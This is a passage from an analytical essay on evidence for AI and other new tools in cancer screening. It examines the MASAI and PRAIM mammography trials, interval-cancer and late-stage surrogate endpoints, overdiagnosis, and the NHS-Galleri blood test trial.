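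The German melanoma panel provides a rough test of this idea. Thin melanomas, which are less likely to spread, were indeed harder to agree on. No diagnosis got a majority for 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick, but this happened for only 3 of the 96 thicker ones. However, a rule that required all eight pathologists to agree would put 368 of the 792 lesions in the middle category, including 7 of the 37 melanomas more than 4 mm thick, where holding back on treatment could be dangerous. (Some of the disagreement was over whether a melanoma was invasive, so a simple vote on "cancer" or "not cancer" would leave fewer lesions in the middle.)

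The size of the middle category also depends on the size of the panel. If each pathologist independently has a 95% chance of calling a lesion cancer, a panel of three will be unanimous about 86% of the time and a panel of eight about 66% of the time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses an alternative called soft labelling, in which the label is a probability. If seven of eight pathologists call a lesion cancer, its label could be 0.875. This preserves the difference between a 7–1 vote and a 4–4 split, which a majority vote or a single middle category would hide. A model trained on such labels estimates what share of pathologists would call the lesion cancer, which is useful but isn't an estimate of benefit.

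A middle category might help more by changing treatment than by changing the model. Adamson and Welch suggest that it could help researchers understand how cancers develop. If doctors monitored some lesions in this category instead of removing them, as one Japanese hospital did with neuroblastoma, they could record which ones grew. Developers could then train models on those outcomes.

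## Has software that finds more breast cancers helped women?

Radiologists have had software that looks for breast cancer since 1998. The first generation of this software and the switch from film to digital X-rays both changed what screening found, but neither clearly helped the women screened. Today's AI systems are far more accurate than the early software, but most studies of them still measure the number of cancers found.

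### Computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. A radiologist read the mammogram as usual, the software then marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist looked again before deciding. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that radiologists used it for 74% of American mammograms in 2008. It cost more than $400 million a year.

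Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led a study of 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using computer-aided detection software during those years. According to NEJM Clinician, their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false positives per 1,000 women without cancer. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change. The researchers concluded that the additional biopsies were "not clearly associated with improved detection of invasive breast cancer", according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*.

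Fenton's team then analysed 1.6 million mammograms from seven states. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that specificity was again lower with the software and sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same. The invasive cancers it helped to find were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* quotes the team's concern that the software "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality".

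Two later American studies, one of them by Fenton's team, reached similar conclusions. The other compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 that they read without it. Both studies found more DCIS with the software, but neither found that it increased the detection of invasive cancer.

The software did better as a substitute for a second radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a trial of 31,057 women that compared one radiologist using the software with two radiologists working without it. The two methods found almost the same number of cancers. This was useful in countries where two radiologists read every mammogram, but it did not show that the software could improve on what two radiologists already found.

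The poor results of computer-aided detection are only weak evidence against today's AI. The old software marked so much healthy tissue that radiologists recalled more women who did not have cancer, whereas the AI in the MASAI trial left the false-positive rate about the same. But the history of the old software shows that a tool can spread to most clinics in a rich country before anyone knows whether it helps patients.

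### From film to digital

Screening programmes replaced X-ray film with digital detectors in the 2000s, mainly to make their work easier, though they also hoped to find more cancers. A meta-analysis of 24 studies, led by Rachel Farber, found that digital mammography detected 0.51 more cancers per 1,000 screens, but that interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, did not fall. They should have fallen if most of the additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms. Estimates of the gain vary between reviews. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer* describes one review that also found a higher detection rate and another that found no evidence of a difference.

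*The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.7 million screens in New South Wales between 2002 and 2016. Radiologists found 4.86 cancers per 1,000 screens with film and 6.11 with digital mammography. More than half of the additional cancers were invasive. Interval cancers also rose, from 2.56 to 2.84 per 1,000 screens.

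These figures mix the effect of the new machines with everything else that changed over 14 years, so the researchers also estimated the trend during the film years and measured how far the digital years departed from it, a method called interrupted time series analysis. At the switch in 2009, detection rose by 0.28 per 1,000 screens for DCIS and fell by 0.21 for invasive cancer, while interval cancers rose by 0.75. Over the next six years, screening found 0.18 more cancers per 1,000 each year, nearly all of them invasive, and interval cancers fell by 0.13 a year. By 2015, screening was finding more than 1 additional cancer per 1,000, but interval cancers had only returned to about their level before the switch.

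The early rise in interval cancers may have occurred because radiologists were still learning to read an unfamiliar kind of image. Farber and colleagues also left out 920,903 screens from an intermediate technology, which could have distorted the trends. They conclude only that the change "may have increased the detection of indolent cancers", since some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screen.

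### Which cancers the AI group had

The MASAI trial is a much stronger test than either of these histories, because after each woman's mammogram was taken, a computer randomly assigned it to AI-supported or standard reading. Most of the women were aged 40 to 74 and came for screening every 18 to 24 months. The sixteen radiologists knew which group's mammograms they were reading, and chose the group by rolling a die before each session. In the AI group, they looked at each mammogram before turning on the software's marks.

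As described earlier, the AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers than the control group. Hernström and colleagues break them down by type:

| Cancers found at screening | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 | +23 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 | +53 |
| Invasive, grade I (low) | 100 | 67 | +33 |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 | +10 |
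| Invasive, grade III (high) | 35 | 29 | +6 |
| Invasive, triple-negative | 16 | 6 | +10 |
| Stage 2 or higher | 73 | 76 | −3 |

The researchers emphasise that the AI group had no more low-grade DCIS than the control group (three cases each). Twelve of the 21 additional cases of DCIS were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. These figures are reassuring about DCIS, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I cancers, which tend to grow slowly. Many grade I cancers eventually cause symptoms, but if AI does overdiagnose invasive cancers, most of the overdiagnosed cancers will be grade I.

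Other figures in the table suggest that AI found dangerous cancers too. Few of the ten additional triple-negative cancers are likely to have been harmless, because cancers of this type often grow quickly and lack the three receptors that several breast cancer drugs target. The largest increase by size was among tumours 11 to 20 mm across (124 against 79), which are small but well above the smallest size that mammography can find.

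The effect of the software also seems to depend on how radiologists use it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 women, in which the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The rates for the whole trial were 6.4 and 5.0, which implies that about 60% more cancers were detected in the AI group than in the control group among the last quarter of the women. Some of that difference is probably chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the AI and trusting it more. They also cite two studies, in Sweden and Hungary, where adding a different AI system raised detection by only 4% to 5%.

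### The "12% reduction"

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over about two years. Gommers and colleagues counted 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if the confidence interval excluded an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The upper limit was 1.18, an 18% increase, so AI narrowly passed. This is a good result for a programme aiming to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers.

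The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If the two groups had received identical screening, chance would have produced a gap of 11 or more cancers about 40% of the time. Yet the Lancet announced in a press release, which ecancer reproduces, that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) repeated the figure. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* went further and called the trial the first to show that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel is enthusiastic about the trial but calls the 12% figure nonsignificant.

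A true 12% reduction in interval cancers would be worth having, but a trial the size of MASAI, with 53,000 women per group, would probably not detect it. Interval cancers are so rare that, by a standard calculation, a trial would need about 590,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

### The other 65 cancers

Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours to begin with. If AI had merely found, at screening, the cancers that would otherwise have surfaced in the next two years, the AI group's additional screen-detected cancers would have been offset by an equal fall in interval cancers. The fall was much smaller:

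| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| Total | 420 | 355 | +65 |

Apart from chance, the remaining 65 cancers are ones that doctors diagnosed in the AI group but would not have diagnosed within two years under standard reading. In each case, AI either brought the diagnosis forward by more than about two years or led to overdiagnosis. The trial's data can't show how many cancers are of each kind. Allowing for chance alone, the total could be anywhere from about 10 to 120.

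The 65 extra cancers in the AI group account for more than half of the improvement in sensitivity. Screening with AI found 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%), against 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group. Removing the 65 from both of the AI group's numbers leaves 273 of 355, or about 77%, and shrinks the gap between the groups from 6.7 percentage points to about 3. The remaining 3 points come from the AI group's 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra cancers explain why Gommers and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in sensitivity but a non-significant fall in interval cancers.

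This calculation is only an illustration and doesn't show that the 65 cancers were harmless. If AI found a dangerous cancer three years early, that should count in its favor, but finding a harmless one raises sensitivity by the same amount.

The problem with sensitivity is clearer for in situ cancers (DCIS). In the AI group, 68 were found at screening and seven between screens, for a sensitivity of 91%. The control group had 45 and four, for a sensitivity of 92%. By this measure AI did not help radiologists find in situ cancers, although those using it found about 50% more. The control group presumably had about as many in situ cancers, but most of the ones its radiologists missed caused no symptoms in the next two years, so nobody counted them as missed.

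The small fall in interval cancers also doesn't show that most of the 76 additional cancers were harmless. Suppose that all 76 would eventually have caused symptoms, at a constant rate and after an average of 3.6 years, one of the estimates of sojourn time mentioned earlier. Then 1 − e^(−2/3.6), or 43%, would have done so within two years, and the AI group should have had about 32 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 37 fewer to 15 more. This result is compatible both with no overdiagnosis among the 76 and with a great deal of it, although the additional triple-negative tumours make it hard to believe that all 76 were harmless.

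### How good a measure is the interval cancer rate?

Interval cancers are probably the best outcome a screening trial can measure within two or three years. As explained earlier, overdiagnosing women at screening can't lower their number. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than screen-detected cancers, so preventing them is more likely to matter.

Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some interval cancers, because many were invisible at the last screen or started growing afterwards. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports that 12.9% of interval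 cancers in a British cohort had been missed, compared with about 20% in the British programme as a whole. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used three-dimensional X-rays, radiologists judged that 18 of 46 interval cancers had been missed or had shown significant early signs. Radiologists in such reviews know that the woman developed cancer, so they are likely to notice things they would reasonably have passed over at the time.

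If 20% to 30% of interval cancers were visible, a reader who caught every visible sign could reduce interval cancers by no more than that. AI might do better by detecting patterns that radiologists can't see. In Google's test on British mammograms, the system detected 25% of interval cancers in retrospect.

*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2021 study of southern Sweden that gives the best idea of what reduction in interval cancers to expect from MASAI. Researchers ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. It gave 143 of them the highest risk score, and for 83 of those it marked the right spot on a mammogram where a radiologist could also see something. Finding all 83 cancers at screening would have reduced interval cancers by 19.3%. With stricter thresholds, at which the programme would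 recall 4% or 1% of women, the reduction would have been 11.2% or 4.7% respectively. MASAI's radiologists recalled 2.1% of the women in the AI group and rejected most of the software's strongest warnings. The trial's estimated reduction of 12% is consistent with this forecast, but a true reduction of half that size would be too.

The interval cancer rate also does not measure harm. A system that finds 76 dangerous cancers and one that finds the same 76 plus 50 harmless ones would have the same rate. Researchers therefore have to report it alongside the total number of cancers in each group. A lower rate does not guarantee fewer deaths either.

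### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, the largest study of AI in breast screening. The study included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites in the German national programme. The software, Vara MG, labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in a mammogram that the software ranked among the most suspicious 1.5%, its "safety net" displayed a warning and the radiologist had to reconsider.

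After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was about the same. But the additional cancers were different from MASAI's:

| Cancers per 1,000 women (adjusted) | With AI | Without AI | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% (+6% to +31%) |
| DCIS | 1.4 | 0.8 | +68% (+30% to +117%) |
| Invasive | 5.2 | 4.8 | +8% (−4% to +21%) |
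| Invasive, low-grade | 1.2 | 0.9 | +30% (+1% to +68%) |
| Invasive, high-grade | 0.6 | 0.8 | −29% (−48% to −1%) |

DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancer was concentrated in the lower grades and could be due to chance. Taken at face value, this is the pattern that an increase in overdiagnosis would produce.

PRAIM was not randomised, though. The radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and they could see beforehand whether the AI had labelled it normal. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms labelled normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, because it had better zoom functions and because colleagues who used different programs couldn't easily see each other's notes when they met to discuss a difficult case. Mammograms read without AI support were therefore more likely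 to show cancer to begin with. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to change their analysis plan because of it.

To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given which radiologists were reading and whether the AI had labelled the mammogram normal. Before the adjustment, the AI group had a detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000 and a recall rate of 44.5 per 1,000, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the group read without AI. After it, the AI group's recall rate was slightly lower than the other group's, at 37.4 against 38.3. The researchers also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. If the method was working, this should have shown little or no difference, and they found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −10% to +12%, so the check could have missed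 a moderate bias.

The adjustment also makes no distinction among mammograms that the AI did not label normal. If radiologists were more likely to switch to their old software for the most obviously suspicious mammograms, they would have moved some of the more advanced cancers into the comparison group. This could help explain the fall in high-grade cancers, the strangest figure in the table, since it is hard to see why a warning system would make radiologists find fewer of them. The pathology records also lacked a grade for 5.1% of invasive cancers in the AI group, compared with 1.8% in the comparison group.

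A more worrying possibility is that radiologists paid less attention to mammograms with a "normal" label. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 such mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The difference of 16 is only 0.06 per 1,000 women screened, while high-grade cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Inattention therefore can't explain most of the fall, even if all 16 were high-grade.

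The results are more favourable for the cancers that can be traced directly to the AI's warnings, most of which were invasive. Radiologists who changed their minds after a warning diagnosed 204 cancers, including 142 invasive cancers and 61 cases of DCIS, or about 0.5 and 0.2 per 1,000 women. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed them. The warnings account for less than half of the 0.6 additional cases of DCIS per 1,000. Either the AI also led radiologists to DCIS in some other way, or the two groups still differed after the adjustment.

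The study followed some women for as little as 200 days, which is too short to count interval cancers. The researchers planned to count them after two to three years.

### Studies published since January 2026

Two more studies appeared in March 2026, and both found more cancers. In a Spanish trial, AI alone cleared the low-risk scans, and radiologists read only the remaining third or so. Institut national du cancer's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* gives detection rates of 7.3 per 1,000 for this approach and 6.3 for standard reading. Recalls rose by 14.8%, above the limit the researchers had set. Allegretto notes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the positive predictive value held steady. Detection improved on ordinary digital mammograms but not on three-dimensional scans.

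The GEMINI study in the United Kingdom used AI to check mammograms that radiologists had already cleared. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that this found 10.4% more cancers. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a panel of senior radiologists reviewed each case the AI flagged, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might indicate cancer. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the lower threshold for recall.

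Neither study can show whether AI reduces interval cancers, because the researchers applied both methods to the same women. If AI finds a cancer that the radiologists missed, the woman gets treatment, so nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

The newest result is the first to show a clear fall in interval cancers, although MRI detected the cancers. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial in Sweden, an AI system called AISmartDensity analysed mammograms that radiologists had judged negative and identified women at high risk of cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of these women to have an MRI scan or not. The trial counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes as early detection failures. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 4.8 such failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1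 per 1,000 without over 27 months. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly three women with MRI and 17 without.

The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Interval cancers are also a better outcome measure than the number of cancers found, because finding a small, harmless tumour on MRI doesn't reduce them. Women in both groups had high AI scores, so the trial shows that MRI finds cancers early in such women, but not that AI chooses them better than another method would. As evidence for that, the researchers cite DENSE, an earlier trial that gave MRI to women with very dense breasts. Interval cancers fell by 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE and by 19.4 in ScreenTrustMRI. The comparison is suggestive, but the two trials studied different women. MRI is also much more sensitive than mammography and could overdiagnose some women while helping others,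 so the total number of cancers in each group matters too.

### The case for using AI now

Defenders of AI-supported screening can reasonably say that critics ask for more evidence for it than for other changes to screening. Programmes moved from film to digital mammography without a trial of the effect on deaths. In Science Media Centre Spain's article, the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists among the MASAI trial's strengths that it was randomised, took place in ordinary clinics and included more than 100,000 women.

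They also point to the kinds of cancer AI finds. Most of MASAI's additional screen-detected cancers were small, invasive and node-negative, and the interval cancers in the AI group looked less threatening. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group against 89 in the control group, 38 against 48 larger than 20 mm, and 43 against 59 of the more aggressive subtypes. All three differences are in the direction a benefit would produce. But the three categories overlap, so they are not independent pieces of evidence, and each difference is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers present the differences as descriptive, whereas the press release presented them as reductions of 16%, 21% and 27%.

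The 44% reduction in readings, with almost no increase in false positives, is better established. This reduction is useful because many countries are short of breast radiologists, and its value doesn't depend on whether the additional cancers were dangerous. A programme could also save this time without finding more cancers, by setting its thresholds so that the detection rate stayed the same.

It is unclear how far these results apply elsewhere. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that only one randomised trial, which tested one system in one country, had shown an increase in detection. England launched a study of nearly 700,000 women in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

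### What the next screening round could settle

The women in MASAI were due for screening again about two years after the trial's first round. If AI had found cancers that standard reading would have found at that next screen, the AI group should have fewer left to find. Suppose radiologists reading without AI would normally find 250 cancers in each group at the second screen. If all 65 of the additional cancers AI found in the first round would otherwise have been found in the second, the radiologists would find only 185 in the AI group, a gap too large to be chance. If only 30 would have been found then, the radiologists would find 220, and the gap could be chance.

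For this to work, radiologists would have to read both groups' mammograms the same way, without AI. If they used AI for everyone, the totals would converge even if AI had overdiagnosed women in both groups. The mammography trials that screened their control group at the end had the same problem. If radiologists used AI only for the original AI group, AI would keep adding new cancers to that group's total, and researchers would need several rounds to see whether the control group caught up.

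A shortfall of exactly 65 would show that standard screening would have found the same number of cancers two years later, but it would not prove that AI had helped anyone. Some of those cancers could still be harmless. AI would then be adding little to the overdiagnosis that screening already causes, apart from diagnosing some women two years sooner. To learn whether the earlier diagnoses did any good, researchers would have to compare how advanced the two groups' cancers were by then. Hernström and colleagues expect fewer advanced cancers in the AI group, but say that only longer follow-up can confirm it.

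## Can fewer late-stage cancers stand in for fewer deaths?

Doctors describe how far a cancer has spread by its stage, from stage I (small and confined to one place) to stage IV (present in distant parts of the body). Researchers who can't wait for a screening trial to count deaths often count late-stage cancers instead, usually stages III and IV. This is a better proxy than the number of cancers detected, because a test can't do well on it just by finding more disease. But fewer late-stage diagnoses lead to fewer deaths only if finding a cancer earlier changes what happens to the patient.

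### What has to be true

Webb and colleagues say that screening trials which measure deaths need thousands of participants and take 5 to 15 years. Late-stage diagnoses come sooner and are more common than deaths, so a trial can detect a fall in them more easily. In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) simulated trials in which screening prevented deaths. On average, 76% of these trials showed a statistically significant fall in advanced cancers, but only 37% showed a significant fall in deaths.

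Fewer late-stage cancers can stand in for fewer deaths only if screening affects deaths solely by changing the stage at which doctors diagnose cancers. The cancers that screening catches at an early stage instead of a late one must also be as curable as other early-stage cancers.

Suppose that without screening, 1,000 people in a large group would get late-stage bowel cancer and 1,000 would get early-stage bowel cancer. In the simulation, 65% of the late-stage patients and 20% of the early-stage patients die of it, for a total of 850 deaths. If screening catches a fifth of the late-stage cancers early, there are 800 late-stage and 1,200 early-stage patients, of whom 520 and 240 die, for a total of 760 deaths, or 11% fewer. But if the 200 cancers caught early were already as incurable as the other late-stage cancers, 65% of those patients still die. Deaths then stay at 850, even though late-stage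 diagnoses fell by 20%.

In general, let A and E be the numbers of late-stage and early-stage cancers without screening, and let a and e be the shares of those patients who die. If screening multiplies the number of late-stage cancers by θ and the condition holds, it multiplies deaths by

[θ·A·a + (E + (1 − θ)·A)·e] / [A·a + E·e].

The fall in deaths depends heavily on the gap between a and e. The last column of this table applies the formula to the simulation's assumptions about six cancers:

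| Cancer | Late-stage patients who die | Early-stage patients who die | Fall in deaths if late-stage cancers fall by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 90% | 10% | 17% |
| Prostate | 28% | 4% | 12% |
| Ovary | 70% | 25% | 11% |
| Bowel | 65% | 20% | 11% |
| Breast | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Liver | 95% | 85% | 1% |

These figures are loosely based on old trials, and treatment has improved since. Still, they show that when a test screens for many cancers at once, a 20% fall in late-stage diagnoses could prevent many deaths or hardly any, depending on which cancers account for the fall.

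### The share of cancers found late

Reports on screening often give the share of cancers found at a late stage. Overdiagnosis distorts this figure in the same way it distorts survival rates, by adding harmless cancers to the denominator. If 50 of 100 cancers are late-stage and screening adds 25 harmless ones, the share falls from 50% to 40% even though no one has avoided a late-stage diagnosis. Webb and colleagues describe two trials of chest X-rays for lung cancer in which this seems to have happened. The screened groups had a lower share of tumours that surgeons could not remove, but no fewer of these tumours and no fewer deaths.

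The number of late-stage cancers per person randomised largely avoids this problem. Harmless cancers could affect it only if some of them were late-stage at diagnosis, which would make screening look worse. Lead time can also distort the count temporarily. If screening finds a stage III cancer two years before it would have caused symptoms, the screened group's count is one higher for those two years. Sasieni and colleagues therefore say that follow-up must continue for at least one screening interval after the last screen.

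Like the interval cancer rate, the late-stage rate can't show how much overdiagnosis there is. This is a limitation of the US WISDOM trial, published in 2025, which compared yearly mammograms with screening intervals that a risk model set for each woman. Its main outcome, the rate of advanced breast cancer, was no worse in the group that followed the model's intervals, which is good evidence that screening low-risk women less often did not let many more cancers become advanced. But that rate would have been about the same whether the model's intervals caused more overdiagnosis than yearly screening or less, and reducing overdiagnosis is one of the main reasons for adjusting screening to risk.

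### When stage shifted and deaths did not

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) is the usual example of cancer stage being a misleading proxy for deaths. It compared women who had no screening with women screened by ultrasound alone or by ultrasound and a blood test for the protein CA-125. Stage IV ovarian cancer was significantly less common in the screened women, but deaths from ovarian cancer were not.

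Sasieni and colleagues dispute the conclusion many people have drawn from this. The stage IV result came from an analysis the researchers chose after seeing the data, and a trial can miss a real fall in deaths. In their simulations of effective ovarian cancer screening, 80% of trials found a significant fall in advanced cancers and 47% found a significant fall in deaths. So at least 33% of the simulated trials found a significant fall in advanced cancers but not in deaths, as UKCTOCS did.

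This shows only that chance could have produced the UKCTOCS result. The result would also look the same if the women whose cancers screening caught before stage IV were going to die of them anyway. The benefit of earlier diagnosis also depends on treatment. Webb and colleagues note that newer drugs have improved survival for women with advanced ovarian cancer since the trial. As late-stage patients live longer, preventing the same number of late-stage diagnoses saves fewer lives.

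### Why the reviews of past trials disagree

Three reviews of screening trials, published in 2024 and 2025, examined this question. Feng and colleagues included 39 trials, Dai and colleagues 33, and Rebolj and colleagues 57. For each trial, the reviewers compared the effect of screening on advanced cancers with its effect on deaths. If the correlation between the two effects across trials was close to 1, researchers might trust the first to predict the second.

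Dai and colleagues found a strong association between late-stage cancers and deaths, but Feng and colleagues were more doubtful. In The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, one of the researchers explains that they could study only five types of cancer. Multi-cancer tests detect many others, for which nobody knows how late-stage diagnoses relate to deaths. Rebolj and colleagues suggested that the reviews disagreed because they included different trials, and because the trials defined advanced cancer differently and counted cancers and deaths at different times.

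Sasieni and colleagues think the method itself is at fault. They generated thousands of imaginary results under three assumptions and calculated the correlation that a review would find each time:

| Cancer | Screening prevents deaths entirely by changing stage | Screening has no effect | Screening changes stage but not deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Ovary | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
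| Bowel | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Prostate (longer follow-up) | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Liver | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Breast | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| All combined | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The correlation between fewer late-stage cancers and fewer deaths was only 0.61 when stage accounted for the whole effect of screening, and still 0.41 when it accounted for none. A reviewer who found a correlation of 0.58 could not tell from that figure whether it came from breast screening that works as intended or liver screening that prevents no deaths.

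Chance explains both results. Suppose screening cuts late-stage diagnoses by 20% but never prevents a death. In some trials, the screened group will happen to include fewer people who were going to develop late-stage cancer, so it will have unusually few late-stage diagnoses and unusually few deaths. In other trials, it will include more of these people, and both figures will be higher. The two figures are therefore correlated across trials even though screening has no effect on deaths. Chance also affects each figure separately, which keeps the correlation below 1 when the condition does hold.

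Fitting a line through the trials worked better than calculating a correlation. The researchers used the line to predict how a 15% fall in advanced cancers would affect deaths. When the effect on deaths came entirely through stage, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval averaged 0.93, which means a predicted fall in deaths of at least 7%. When none of the effect came through stage, the upper end averaged 1.03, which correctly allowed for no benefit.

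Even if a proxy closely tracked deaths prevented in earlier trials, it can fail for a new test. Sasieni and colleagues give the example of screening attendance. Across several similar trials, those with higher attendance might prevent more deaths, and attendance would predict the benefit almost perfectly. Suppose a new trial then has excellent attendance, but its hospitals are so overwhelmed that nobody with a positive result sees a doctor before symptoms appear. Attendance would predict a large benefit even though the screening had none.

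### Checking the causal steps

Sasieni and colleagues propose testing each step by which screening is supposed to prevent deaths. Before a trial, researchers would use cancer registries to check that late-stage patients die much more often than early-stage patients, and that late-stage cancers cause a large share of deaths. They suggest going ahead if, for example, five-year fatality is at least 30 percentage points higher for late-stage than early-stage patients and late-stage cancers account for at least half of deaths.

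Researchers would also run the screening test on patients who had just been diagnosed without screening, and then follow their survival. This matters particularly for blood tests that look for fragments of tumour DNA. Aggressive tumours tend to release more of this DNA, so an early-stage cancer that the test detects may be more dangerous than one it misses. If so, detected stage I cancers would have a worse outlook than stage I cancers in general. Researchers would therefore use both the stage and the blood result to predict each patient's risk of death, and compare the total predicted deaths in the two groups.

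If a trial then found fewer advanced cancers, health services could start a pilot programme while researchers waited for data on deaths. They would compare survival after screen-detected cancers, interval cancers and cancers in people who had never been screened. They would also check that people with screen-detected cancers received prompt and proper treatment.

These checks would catch some failures that a correlation would miss. The pilot's survival comparison is the weakest check, because lead time and length bias affect it and people who choose screening may be healthier. The researchers call their numerical cut-offs arbitrary, and they also have a stake in the question. Sasieni is a paid scientific adviser to GRAIL, which sells a multi-cancer blood test, and is the lead statistician on the trial of that test. The trial's main outcome is late-stage cancer.

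### NHS-Galleri

GRAIL's test, Galleri, examines fragments of DNA in the blood. *The Terminator* explains that the test uses a machine-learning algorithm to judge whether they come from healthy or cancerous cells. The algorithm looks for patterns of methylation (chemical tags on the DNA) and predicts which organ a cancer is in. The NHS-Galleri trial, which GRAIL funded, took blood from 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77 and randomly assigned them to two groups. Laboratories tested the blood of one group and stored the blood of the other. Participants gave blood up to three times, a year apart, and only those with a positive test heard the result.

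*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors found cancer within a year of 937 of the 1,801 positive tests (52%). Only about 0.45% of tests in people without cancer were false positives. The test missed more than two-thirds of the cancers diagnosed within a year of testing. It found 89% of liver and bile duct cancers but only 2.5% of melanomas.

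Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues first presented the main results at a conference in June 2026 and published them that September in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*. The main outcome was the rate of stage III and IV cancers among 12 types that cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The researchers had projected that this rate would fall by about 20%.

| Cancers of the 12 types | Test group | Control group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
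|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.30) |
| Stage III or IV | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) |
| Stage IV | 342 | 397 | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |

Late-stage cancers did not fall, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 8% over this period. The test group had fewer stage IV cancers than the control group but more stage III cancers (360 against 287). The test looks better when judged by the share of cancers found at stage III or IV, which was 50% in the test group and 53% in the control group. Sasieni and colleagues reject that measure because overdiagnosis could lower it without reducing advanced disease.

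The trial's own announcement emphasises detection. According to NHS-Galleri, adding the test to existing NHS screening "detected four times more cancers than NHS screening alone". Across all cancer types, screening did find 1,173 cancers in the test group and only 290 in the control group. But the total number of cancers was just 7% higher:

| | Test group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
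| Found by the blood test | 937 | 0 | +937 |
| Found by existing NHS screening | 236 | 290 | −54 |
| Found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 | −646 |
| Total | 3,637 | 3,400 | +237 |

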